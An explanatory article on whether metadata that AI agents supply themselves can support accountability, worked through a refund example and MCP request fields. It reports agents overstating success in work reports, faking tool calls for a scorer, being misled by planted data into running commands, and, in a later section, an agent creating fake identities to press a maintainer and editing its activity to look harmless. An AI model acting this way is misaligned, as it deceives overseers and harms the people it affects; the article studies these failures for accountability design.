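# Can Metadata Supplied by AI Agents Be Trusted for Accountability? Forgery, Omission and the Mechanisms Against Them

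## Delegated agents and what accountability requires

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for someone else, such as looking up a customer, sending an email or moving money. The agent's requests to other systems usually include information about the request, called metadata. This typically includes the agent's name, the person it works for, a reason for the request and an identifier that links it to earlier steps. Companies log this metadata, and when an action turns out to be wrong, investigators use the logs to find out who asked for it.

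Much of that information comes from the agent or its client software. When they choose a field's value and the receiver does not check it, the field is self-reported. A false value in such a field counts as forgery, whether someone lied or a model made a mistake. Omission means that the field, or the whole record, is missing when an investigator needs it. A company that relies on self-reported metadata can blame the wrong employee for a payment, or find nobody to hold responsible.

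### How an instruction becomes an action

Suppose Ana, who works in customer support at an online shop, writes to the shop's support agent: "We charged order 7731 twice, please refund $480." The agent reads the order history, concludes that a refund is due, and starts a second agent, called a sub-agent, to handle the payment. The sub-agent's language model produces a structured call, which specifies an operation and its inputs. Client software, the ordinary program around the model, packs the call into a network request. The request goes through a gateway, a server that every request between agents and services must pass through and that the agent does not control. It then reaches the payment service, which moves the money.

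Ana is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agents act. The shop is the operator, which runs the agents and controls their software and infrastructure. The delegation chain is the sequence from Ana through the agent and the sub-agent to the payment service. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes nearly the same parties but calls each one a "principal", because each has authority or obligations that bear on the call. It separates them because conventional software ties an action to one logged-in user, whereas with an agent, the party that chose the action, the person who asked for it, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different.

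Ana's identity can be lost along this chain without anyone intending it. The support agent summarises her message for the sub-agent and may leave out who wrote it. The sub-agent then calls the payment service with a credential that belongs to the shop's software. Surapani and colleagues also separate the path of authority from the path of information. In the refund example, an old note in the order history gives its writer no authority over payments, but the model reads it, and it can influence what the model writes.

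Once the payment service has finished, the pieces of the record look like this:

| Field | Value | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| instruction | "We charged order 7731 twice, please refund $480" | Ana |
| operation | refund, order 7731 | the sub-agent's model |
| amount | $480.00 | the sub-agent's model |
| reason | duplicate charge | the sub-agent's model |
| requested_by | Ana | the sub-agent's model |
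| agent_name | support-agent | the client software |
| trace_id | a code linking the request to earlier steps | the client software |
| received_from | the shop's agent system | the gateway |
| received_at | 14:02:11 | the gateway |
| refund_id, status | R-5519, completed | the payment service |

Ana's own sentence stays in the shop's chat history, and the payment service never receives it. Everything the service learns about her comes from the model. (The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open protocol for connecting agents to tools, has its own rules for the metadata that travels with a request.)

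Errors in these fields have different consequences. If the model writes 4,800 instead of 480, the payment service refunds $4,800 and the shop's accounts are out by $4,320. The service pays the same sum to the same customer whatever name is in requested_by, so an error there can sit in the log for years without causing trouble until somebody needs the name. The gateway and the payment service recorded only a connection, a time and a completed payment, so neither has direct evidence that Ana was involved.

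### What an audit has to establish

Suppose that a week later the customer's bank reports that there was no duplicate charge, and the shop wants to know who is answerable for the $480. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates three concepts that this question tends to conflate. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether the system complied with the rules and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability means that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to do this. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from that evidence. The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. If the shop's agents never produced the evidence, even an excellent auditor may not be able to answer the shop's question. A monitoring dashboard may not answer it either, because it can show that a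 refund took place without showing who wanted it.

They write the result of a defensible audit as a verdict with five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ): the action s, its context c, the finding ν (comply or violate), the responsible party or chain r, and the guarantee σ that protects the record. Each part needs its own condition, and if any condition is missing, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

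| Condition | Question about the refund | A record that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What exactly did the sub-agent do? | An entry for "payment call" with no amount or order number |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? Was this the first attempt, and did anyone approve it? | A clean success, with no trace of an earlier try for $960 that a spending limit blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the refund respect the shop's rule that a supervisor approves anything over $250? | An entry with no approval field |
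| Responsibility attribution | Does the chain run all the way back to Ana? | An entry with only the sub-agent's name |
| Evidence integrity | Could anyone have changed the record since? | A database row that an administrator can edit |

Because the approval field is missing, no one can tell from the record whether the refund followed or broke the rule. Nian and colleagues treat this undecidable case as a third outcome, alongside compliance and violation.

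Their treatment of responsibility is fairly strict. They list the chain from the immediate executor back to the principal, which for the refund is the sub-agent, the support agent and Ana. Then they measure how much of the chain an auditor can recover, starting from the executor. If a log holds only the sub-agent's name, the auditor can recover one link out of three. That log scores 1 on average depth but 0 on attribution completeness, the share of actions whose whole chain is recoverable. The zero seems right for accountability, because the sub-agent may have ceased to exist a second after the payment, and the shop cannot discipline it or ask it to pay the money back.

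However, none of the five conditions separately tests whether an entry was true when it was written. Evidence integrity, which Nian and colleagues define on a scale from no protection to signed records, concerns changes made after the software has written an entry. If the model wrongly wrote "Ben", even the best-protected log will preserve that error. Attribution completeness compares the recovered chain with the true one, which an experimenter knows but an investigator does not. Nian and colleagues do observe that a system cannot support attribution if its agents do not authenticate one another.

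The paper's own evidence also shows how records can fail to trace an action back to a human. Aegis, one of the tools it reports on, intercepts an agent's calls before they run. It kept a signed record of each intercepted call's tool name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision, but identified only the immediate executor and the session, not the full chain behind them. The researchers built all the tools behind the paper's evidence, and they acknowledge that they have not yet carried out a complete audit on a single deployed system. They also argue only informally that the five conditions are enough. The conditions work well as a checklist of what an investigator would be missing, which is how they are used in the refund example.

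### Identification, authentication, authorisation, attribution

Identification is a claim about who someone is, such as the "support-agent" label that the client software puts in the request. Authentication checks that claim, for instance when the gateway makes the client prove that it holds a secret key the shop issued to its agent system. Authorisation determines what an authenticated party may do, such as issue refunds up to $500. Attribution connects a past action to those who asked for it, decided on it and carried it out.

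A request can pass the checks on identity and permission and still fail on attribution. The gateway recognises the shop's agent system, and the system has permission to issue refunds, but nothing in the log links the refund to Ana. Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap, and they consider such a call more dangerous than one that fails authentication because it looks legitimate. They have a point as far as accountability is concerned, since the gateway rejects a caller that cannot authenticate but lets the refund through. They cite a 2026 industry survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. One such survey is weak evidence for an exact figure, and they qualify it themselves with "if representative".

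If Ana instead gives the agent her own password, the payment service authenticates it as Ana and logs its actions as hers. *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this practice as common and argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. The shop could then distinguish a refund Ana made by hand from one an agent made for her. With a shared password, Ana has no good way to show that she never saw a refund the agent made.

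Authorisation also concerns how much authority each party passes on. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits the authority each agent receives. For example, Ana may be allowed to refund $500, and the sub-agent only the $480 on this one order. As the chain grows, it becomes harder for the last service to check who is acting for whom and within what limits. *AI Identity* (2026) finds no production-ready standard that traces authority through several agents back to the human in a form every service along the way can verify.

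*SARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework for agents, puts a full attribution in every log entry: the chain of principals and agents, the agent that planned the action, the agent that executed it, the tool, the authority in force at that moment, and the rules the system checked, with their outcomes. For the refund, the support agent planned the action and the sub-agent executed it. An entry that reads only "the agent decided to refund $480" doesn't show whether Ana delegated the decision or the agent made it by itself. The list is good, but a careless or dishonest client could fill in every item on it, so it matters a great deal who writes the entry.

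In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) also separate these matters, asking the public open questions about identification, authentication, authorisation and auditing in turn. They ask, for example, which metadata is essential to an agent's identity and how to bind an agent's actions back to human authorisation. The planned project covers only agents inside an enterprise and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. The refund falls outside that scope if the payment service belongs to another company, because the shop's agent is then external to that company.

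### Hashes, signatures and tokens

Most proposed remedies rest on a few cryptographic tools, and each of them proves less than its name may suggest.

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a fixed procedure computes from a piece of data. SHA-256, a common one, turns a refund record of any length into 64 characters. The same record always gives the same code, but changing the refund from 480 to 481 gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly construct a second record with a matching code, so an auditor who kept last week's hash can detect any change to the record since. The hash doesn't show who wrote the record, and someone who can replace both the record and the stored hash can do so undetected.

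A digital signature links a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret, while everyone else can have the matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a code from the message, usually from its hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key produced the code for exactly this message. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol combines hashes and signatures by expressing the user's authorisation as a signed statement and tying that statement to the contents of the transaction by hash. Under such a scheme, a signed approval for a $480 refund would not match a request for $4,800.

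The signature proves only that somebody used the key. The message could still be false, and if the shop's software holds the key, Ana may not have been involved. Surapani and colleagues distinguish showing that a key-holder signed, which current methods do reliably, from showing that a human understood and intended the particular result, which remains an open problem. Ana approved a goal in plain language and a language model turned it into a payment call, so more cryptography would not show what she had in mind.

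A token is a piece of data that an issuing server gives to a client and that the client presents with its requests. OAuth, the standard that many web services use for delegated access, works with tokens that can specify which service should accept them, what the holder may do and when the permission expires. The issuer can sign the token so that the payment service can detect alterations. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. The same is true of fixed API keys (long-lived secret codes for calling a service), so, as NIST points out, neither proves identity. Other tokens also require the client to show that it controls a particular key, so a stolen copy is of little use alone. Even then, the permission is usually general. A token that allows "issue refunds" need not contain any reference to Ana, order 7731 or the reason for the payment.

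### Ben, or no one

Two faults in the refund record are a fair test of any remedy. In one, Ana asks for the refund but requested_by contains Ben's name. Ben may have handled the same order last month and the model may have copied his name from an old note, or somebody may have set the field on purpose. The auditor then recovers a chain of the right length that ends with a plausible employee. Nothing in the record gives the auditor a reason to doubt it, so Ben has to prove that he did not ask for the refund.

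In the other case, the record names no one. If the entry exists but the field is empty, the auditor at least knows what is missing and can look for Ana in the chat history. If the agent's log has no entry for the refund, the auditor may not know to look for anything unless someone compares the log with the payment service's books, which show that $480 left the account.

A remedy for forgery or omission can miss the other fault or even encourage it. A signature on a request can verify even when the request falsely names Ben. If the payment service rejects every request with an empty requested_by field, the quickest way for a client to get its refunds through is to enter any name, whether or not it is correct.

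## What a self-reported field can prove

If a client enters "Ana" only because the payment service requires a name, the log looks the same as it would if Ana had asked for the refund. The log is evidence that the client sent "Ana", but not of why. Every self-reported field has this weakness, wherever it appears in the message, because the client chooses the value.

Suppose the shop's gateway replaces whatever the model wrote in requested_by with the name of the employee logged in to the chat. The field keeps its label and its place in the request, but it is no longer self-reported, because the gateway now fills it in from the chat login.

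Copying a value to another place has no such effect. Clients that use MCP copy the name of the tool they are calling from the body of the request into an HTTP header, a line at the top of a web request that a gateway can read without opening the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires a server that reads the body to reject the request if the two values differ. This stops a client from naming a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the body. But the client wrote both copies, so a match is no evidence that anything else in the request is true.

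A value can also arrive from the client without being self-reported. If an MCP server needs more information during a task, it can give the client a block of data called requestState, which the client returns with its next attempt. The server chose the data, but the client could have altered it before returning it. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a guide for developers, therefore classes the data as untrusted and recommends a seal. The server computes a code from the data with a secret key, and later rejects the data if the code no longer matches. The seal should also cover the principal, the original request and an expiry time, so that a client cannot reuse data from Ana's request in Ben's. The server can rely on a sealed value because the seal shows that the server chose it.

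### What an MCP client has to send

A great deal of agent software depends on the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its main software development kits (SDKs) are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement for the revision of 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Before that revision, a client gave its name, version and abilities once, in an opening exchange called a handshake. The revision removed the handshake, and every request now carries its own metadata in a part called `_meta`, so that any copy of a server can handle any request.

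Here is the body of the refund request, in the format of the specification's own examples (the headers sent with it repeat the protocol version, the method and the tool's name):

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "order": "7731",
      "amount": 480,
      "reason": "duplicate charge",
      "requested_by": "Ana"
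    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "support-agent",
        "version": "1.0.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The model writes everything under "arguments", and the client software writes everything under `_meta`. The protocol version identifies which edition of the rules the client follows. The capabilities field lists optional features the client supports, such as asking the user a question, and the empty braces mean it supports none. The protocol reserves no metadata field for the principal, so Ana's name can appear only where the payment service provides a field for it, in this case among the tool's arguments.

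| Field | Required? | If it is missing | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| protocolVersion | Yes | The server rejects the request | The server rejects the request or reads it by the wrong rules |
| clientCapabilities | Yes | The server rejects the request | The client receives a question it cannot answer, or an error it could have avoided |
| clientInfo (name and version) | No, only recommended | The server handles the request | Nothing in the protocol brings it to light |

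All three fields are self-reported, but a false version or capability tends to cause trouble for the client that sent it. If the client claims that it can question the user when it cannot, the server may send a question and the refund will stall. A false name causes no such trouble, because nothing in the protocol depends on the name.

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes the names that clients and servers give themselves as "self-reported by the sender" and unverified by the protocol. It says the names are intended for display, logging and debugging, and advises developers not to change a program's behaviour because of them or rely on them for security decisions. The working draft on the official Model Context Protocol site has the same note, word for word. The advice is worded as "should not", which in technical standards is a strong recommendation that permits exceptions.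 A payment service could therefore grant refunds to any client calling itself "support-agent" without breaking the protocol, though doing so would be unwise.

The Model Context Protocol proposal behind the new design required the client's name, but the final revision only recommends it. According to the Model Context Protocol guide, a server built with the official TypeScript SDK handles a request that has no name but rejects a name in the wrong format. The change does little harm to accountability, because a required name would have been just as unverified.

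A developer enters the name when setting up the client, and the SDK attaches it to each request. The Model Context Protocol documentation for the Python SDK labels the field "SDK-managed". But requests can also be sent without an SDK. An example from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, uses curl, a general-purpose tool for sending web requests, and gives the client's name as "curl-client". Anyone who typed "support-agent" there instead would produce the same metadata as the shop's own software.

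A client that calls itself "support-agent" in a thousand requests has still given only an unverified name. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids servers to infer a client's identity from earlier requests on the same connection. Servers verify identity separately, through credentials such as tokens, and the MCP proposal requires them to authenticate every request independently now that there is no handshake. A client with a valid token can still put any name in clientInfo.

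### The argument against relying on self-reports

The advice against basing security decisions on these names applies at least as strongly to decisions about blame. The argument has three premises:

1. The party to be held to account chooses the field's value.
2. The receiver has no independent way to check it.
3. A party at fault can send whatever an innocent party would send.

If all the premises are true, no one can use the field to distinguish a party at fault from an innocent one. The reasoning is valid, but each premise is true only under certain conditions.

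The premise that the party to be held to account chooses the value holds in some disputes but not others. It holds if the payment company accuses the shop of sending refunds that no employee wanted, because the shop runs the software that wrote every field. It doesn't hold if the shop wants to know whether Ana or Ben asked for the refund, because the model wrote requested_by. An ordinary model error is not biased towards protecting either of them, so the field is still evidence about Ana, though weak evidence because the model can make mistakes.

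That changes if Ana, Ben or an outsider can influence the model, for instance by planting text in the order history. Planted text could change requested_by, which the model writes, but it would not normally change clientInfo, which comes from the client software. If the agent can run its own commands, planted text could change clientInfo too, because the agent could then send a request like the curl example. An investigator who knows only that a request came from "the agent" therefore still needs to find out which component wrote a field and who could influence that component.

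The receiver can often check some fields in a request independently but not others. The payment service can look in its own books to see whether it charged order 7731 twice, so it could have caught the false reason before it paid. Its books contain nothing about Ana, so it has to take requested_by on trust. The shop can check that field against its chat history. The chat history is then the evidence, and the field mostly helps the investigator find the right conversation. But if the payment company suspects the shop itself, the chat history is also something that the shop wrote and could have altered.

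A party at fault can easily send what an innocent party would send if the field holds a name, a version number or a reason such as "duplicate charge". It would be difficult if the field had to contain something only Ana could supply, such as a one-time code that the payment company had sent to her phone. But then the payment company would be checking the value, and the field would no longer be self-reported. Signatures work the same way, by requiring something that is hard for anyone else to produce.

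A sender can also be able to send a field that looks right when something is wrong, yet not do so. Many faults come from a bug or a bad configuration that nobody is trying to hide, and a broken client may well leave the field empty or fill it with obvious nonsense. So although a self-report is no protection against a sender who sets out to deceive, self-reports may still carry information on average. Whether they do depends on how often the field looks right when something is wrong.

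### "Approved by Ana" in numbers

Suppose the shop adds a field reading "approved by Ana", which should mean that Ana confirmed the refund before it went out. She does confirm 90% of refunds, and when she does, the field is present 99% of the time. Call q the share of unapproved refunds that carry the field anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability that Ana approved a refund whose record has the field:

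P(approved | field present) = (0.90 × 0.99) / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × q)

The formula can be applied to an invented example of 1,000 refunds. Ana approved 900 of them, and 891 of those have the field. The number of the other 100 that have the field depends on q, which strongly affects the result.

| q | Approved, with the field | Unapproved, with the field | Probability of approval if the field is present | Probability of approval if it is absent |
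|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 891 | 99 | 90% | 90% |
| 5% | 891 | 5 | about 99.4% | about 8.7% |
| 1% | 891 | 1 | about 99.9% | about 8.3% |

If the field is present just as often without approval as with it, neither its presence nor its absence changes the 90% probability of approval. If the field is present in 5% of cases without approval, its presence raises that probability to about 99.4%, and at 1%, to about 99.9%.

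Before anyone reads the field, the odds that Ana approved the refund are 9 to 1. Finding the field multiplies those odds by 0.99/q, which is how often the field appears with approval divided by how often it appears without. That ratio is 1 when q is 99%, about 20 when q is 5%, and 99 when q is 1%. A supplier who says only that the field is present in 99% of approved refunds has left out q, which the shop needs to work out how much the field proves.

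The value of q depends largely on why refunds go unapproved. If the agent sometimes skips the approval step by mistake, and the software writes the field only after an approval, the field will usually be missing from those refunds and q will be low. If somebody has taken over the client, or wants the refund to go through without Ana's knowledge, they can easily add the field and q will be close to 100%. Self-reports are therefore informative when errors are honest and rare, but not when the sender is compromised or has a motive to mislead.

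Most shops would see a mixture of deliberate unapproved refunds and honest errors. Suppose one unapproved refund in ten is deliberate and has the field 99% of the time, while the other nine are honest errors and have it 1% of the time. Then q is 10.8%, and the probability of approval is about 98.8%. If half of the unapproved refunds are deliberate, the probability falls to about 94.7%. Either figure would be accurate enough for a manager who wants a rough count of the month's approvals.

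An investigator has a harder case because investigated refunds are not typical. Suppose that Ana approved only half of the refunds that a bank later disputes, and that 90% of the unapproved ones carry the field because most of them are deliberate. Finding "approved by Ana" then raises the probability that she approved the refund from 50% to only about 52%, so the field is almost useless for a disputed refund, although it was nearly conclusive for an ordinary one.

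The shop could try to measure q by asking Ana about a sample of past refunds. A sample of 200 would contain about 20 unapproved ones, which is too few to tell a q of 1% from one of 5%. A larger sample would fix that, but it would still cover only past refunds. Someone who takes over the client tomorrow can raise q from 1% to 99% without causing an error message. The log would seem to improve, because the field would be present in 990 refunds out of 1,000 instead of 892.

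### Reasons to keep self-reported fields

Self-reported fields are still worth keeping. If refunds begin to fail and every failed request gives the client's version as 1.0.1, the payment company's engineers have a good idea where to look. They have little reason to suspect the version number is false, because a shop that wants its refunds to work gains nothing from misleading the people fixing them. The stakes are also low, since a wrong guess wastes some of the engineers' time but leads to no accusation against anyone.

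Correlation, which means matching records that belong to the same task, is a similar case. The trace_id in the refund request can take an investigator from the payment to the agent's earlier steps and on to Ana's message, which might otherwise take hours to find. If the identifier is wrong through a bug, the investigator usually arrives at an unrelated conversation or at nothing, and notices. The identifier is useful as a pointer to other evidence even though it proves nothing by itself. (MCP reserves metadata fields for a common format of such identifiers.)

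A self-reported field can also expose a falsehood when it contradicts another record. If requested_by contains Ben's name and the staff calendar shows that Ben was on leave that day, one of the two records is wrong. If a request gives its client name as "support-agent" but arrives with the warehouse system's credentials, the gateway can raise an alarm. Neither check is possible if the field is empty. The more detail a sender has to provide, the more records a false account has to match. But agreement proves much less than contradiction, because a careful forger will name an employee who was at work.

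A false statement can also have consequences for whoever made it, even if the receiver could not check it at the time. The payment company's contract might make the shop liable for the accuracy of requested_by. If it later turns out that Ben never asked for the refund, the shop is responsible for the false entry, whether it came from a dishonest employee or a model error. This gives the shop a reason to test its agents and correct their errors, which should reduce q. Liability will not deter an intruder who has stolen the shop's credentials and will not bear the loss. The payment company would also need to show that the statement came from the shop, and a client name that anyone can type is not evidence of that.

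Logging is the riskiest of the uses that MCP's maintainers intend, because investigators may read the logs months later without ever having read the specification's warning that names are unverified. In the database, the name is in a column beside received_from, which the gateway did verify, and the two look equally reliable. A simple precaution is to record where each value came from, for example by naming the self-reported columns claimed_client_name and claimed_requested_by. An auditor who finds Ben's name under claimed_requested_by then has a reason to talk to Ben before accusing him.

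## Forged fields and false reports

Suppose the auditor talks to Ben, and Ben says he never asked for the refund. There are four main ways his name could have got into requested_by, and the log entry looks the same in each case. The model may have made a mistake. Someone may have planted text that led the model to write "Ben". The client software may have changed the name after the model wrote "Ana". Or the name may be a deliberate attempt to deceive the auditor, most likely by a person at the shop but conceivably by the model.

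In these cases, the agent is seldom lying in the normal sense of stating something it believes to be false and wants others to believe, though people tend to describe all of them as lying.

| How "Ben" got into the field | Does the agent lie? | Who is at fault? | What an investigator could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | No | The shop, for relying on a field that nobody checked | Ben asked for the refund |
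| Planted text | No, it repeats someone else's falsehood | Whoever planted the text, and the shop if it did little to keep such text out | Ben asked for the refund, or the model made an ordinary mistake |
| Altered client software | No, the model wrote "Ana" | Whoever altered the software, or its developer if the cause is a bug | The model invented the name |
| Deception by the operator | No, the shop does | The shop | A dishonest employee or a faulty model is to blame |
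| Deception by the model | Possibly | The shop and perhaps the model's developer, since a model cannot pay compensation | The model made an innocent mistake |

### Model error

A model that has read both Ana's message and an old note from Ben can mix up the two names. Most measurements of such errors come from coding agents, because the software around them logs every tool call and researchers can check the agent's account against the log.

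Some errors are in the call itself, as "Ben" would be. *StateMirror* (2026) counts hallucinated tool calls, meaning calls based on false assumptions about the agent's environment. Of 4,398 coding runs, 43.9% contained at least one, as did 32.3% of the runs that solved their task. So a refund that went through correctly doesn't prove that every field in the request was right.

Other errors appear in the report that an agent writes when it has finished. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. They also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated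 its success, for example by reporting "Done" after sending its work to the wrong place. Only 3.8% misstated which actions the agent had taken or when. An agent that reports issuing a refund has therefore probably called the payment service, but it's less safe to assume that the right customer got the right amount. Even the first conclusion may be too generous, because the 339 claims include only those that users challenged, and users notice a program that doesn't work more easily than a false account of how the agent built it.

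Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files, then compared the final reports with the tool calls. They counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs (about 36% of all runs), the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% of the incomplete runs it didn't mention the gap. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce this behaviour, so these rates don't describe everyday work.

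An auditor might use another language model to check an agent's claims against the log. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) tried this on SWE-chat sessions and compared the model's verdicts with hand coding of 99 claims. The log supported 67% of the claims according to the model, but 36% according to the human coding. One agent had reported creating a pull request (a proposed code change) when the log showed only that it had looked at existing work. The 99 claims came from cases that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so neither figure is an error rate for agents in general, and the researchers draw no conclusion from the model's verdicts. A stronger checker can do much better. When Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra their list of typical errors, it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when they simply asked it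 to find any.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, tested a checker that compares an agent's claims with signed records of its tool calls. It caught 94.2% of references to calls that never happened and 87.6% of misstated counts. Basu had inserted errors into 1,200 of the 1,800 responses, so these figures show how well the checker detects errors, not how often agents misreport. Overall, the checker caught 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the correct responses. At those rates, if only one response in 20 contained an error, rather than two in three, 1,000 responses would produce about 46 correct warnings and 38 false ones.

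An agent can also misreport its steps after completing a task. In an informal experiment described in *How Do You Keep Agents From Lying?*, a post on the personal blog wshoffner.dev, one agent completed a task that needed at least two requests but listed only one. An investigator therefore cannot conclude from an impossible log of the refund that the refund never took place.

### Planted text and honest agents

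An agent can also accurately repeat what it read and still be wrong, because someone tampered with the source. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which a model mistakes an outsider's text for information from a trusted tool, such as the name of a comment's author. The agent continues the task its user set, but with false data, whereas in better-known attacks the planted text gives it new instructions.

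In one demonstration, a developer wanted a coding agent to apply a fix recommended by a project's maintainer (someone in charge of the project). The agent mistook an outsider's comment for the maintainer's and ran the command in it. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In another, the same three agents accepted a malicious code change without examining it, because planted text had misled the model into treating the change as already examined. Three web-browsing agents (Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser) clicked buttons the attacker chose. ChatGPT Atlas resisted because it labels the parts of a web page with codes that an attacker can't predict.

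The coding agents did ask the user for approval before they ran the command. However, the same misled model wrote the explanation on the screen, so it presented the command as the maintainer's fix. Choi and colleagues conclude from these screens that users would probably approve the command. This is plausible, but they did not run an experiment with users, so the share of people who would notice the deception is unknown.

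To measure success rates, the researchers first asked six models questions about structured data, such as who wrote the first comment. The planted data misled them in 31% to 43% of attempts with JSON, the format of the refund request, and in 33% to 100% with web pages. They then tested agents based on GPT-5.2 on simulated tasks such as email and banking. Of 108 attacks with false data, 49.1% succeeded, compared with 0.2% of attacks with planted instructions. One filter for malicious input missed all 108, presumably because it looks for instructions and the planted text contained none. Other defences helped, at some cost to the agent's ordinary work:

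| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable codes attached to field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules that restrict the agent's actions | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where each value came from | 0% | 36.5% |

The models in these tests date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. Resisting nearly all planted instructions did not protect a model against planted data, so a supplier's claim that its agent resists prompt injection may cover only planted instructions.

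In the refund example, a customer could plant text in the order history that causes the support agent to mistakenly enter Ben as the person who asked for the refund. An investigator who finds that the model wrote "Ben" might blame a random mistake, and the shop might switch to another model while the next customer does the same thing. The shop could prevent this by keeping a copy of everything the model read, because ordinary software can still extract the real author from it. In the maintainer demonstration, the tool had supplied the true author of the comment, and only the model misread it.

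### Altered client software

The payment service may receive "Ben" even though the model wrote "Ana". A developer might have left a test value in the client software, or an intruder might have replaced part of that software.

Hostile changes of this kind are hard to count, but accidental ones are common. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 47,828 shell calls (commands to a computer's operating system) from real sessions. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls that contained code, special character codes or long text. When it changed backslashes, the wrong action ran with no reported error in 80.7% of cases.

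Judgements based on the agents' recorded steps blamed the model for 95.1% of the failures in these sessions, although the path between the model and the program had caused more than half. If each failure had a single cause, the judgements wrongly blamed the model for at least 45% of the failures. The model could easily be wrongly blamed for the refund too, since it is supposed to write the requested_by field. To catch the change, an investigator needs to compare the model's own output with the request that reached the gateway. Even that comparison fails if the altered software also wrote the record of the model's output.

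### Deliberate deception

If a manager at the shop wants Ben's name on refunds that Ben never requested, a small change to the agent's configuration is enough. Testing the model for dishonesty would reveal nothing, because the agent is then just a tool. The shop can also plausibly blame a model mistake, and the payment company can't easily prove that a particular false name was intentional. It would have a better chance with a large number of refunds. Honest errors should sometimes hurt the shop, so a long series of errors that all protect the same manager would be suspicious.

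Whether a model can deceive on its own account is a harder question. Some evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. After a public challenge, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

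Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone. But AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' safety filters and given the agents internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within the rules. AISI also can't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, "lie" may be the wrong word. Either way, its messages were forgeries, because they were false and meant to win approval.

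Fake identities are a particular problem for accountability because each one looks like a separate witness. If a supervisor's account confirms that Ben asked for the refund, the auditor has to find out whether the account belongs to a real supervisor. AISI discovered the activity because its security monitoring, which the agent did not control, detected unusual network traffic.

Many false reports fall somewhere between a mistake and a lie. When agents in the file-review test claimed a complete review, the text the model was working from already contained evidence that they had skipped files. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) also found that agents were 93.6% accurate when researchers asked them directly about the state of their task, but readers could recover only 52.0% of that information from the agents' reports. An agent can therefore give a wrong or incomplete report even when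 it has the right answer.

One possible explanation is that training rewards work that looks finished. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier o3 model to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, though they have not tested whether this causes the overclaiming they observed. They also cite a July 2026 incident in which agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts, expecting a scorer to inspect them. If training does have this effect, a model could be most likely to write "approved by Ana" where a missing approval would make its work look incomplete, even if no one intended this.

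### How a false name spreads

Suppose the customer's planted text has convinced the support agent that Ben asked for the refund. The support agent tells the sub-agent, "Ben has requested a refund of $480." The sub-agent can't see the order history or the chat, so it copies Ben's name into requested_by. The gateway confirms that the request comes from the shop's system and passes it on. The payment service pays the refund and stores Ben's name. Later, another agent uses the payment database to list employees with unusually many refunds, and Ben is on the list.

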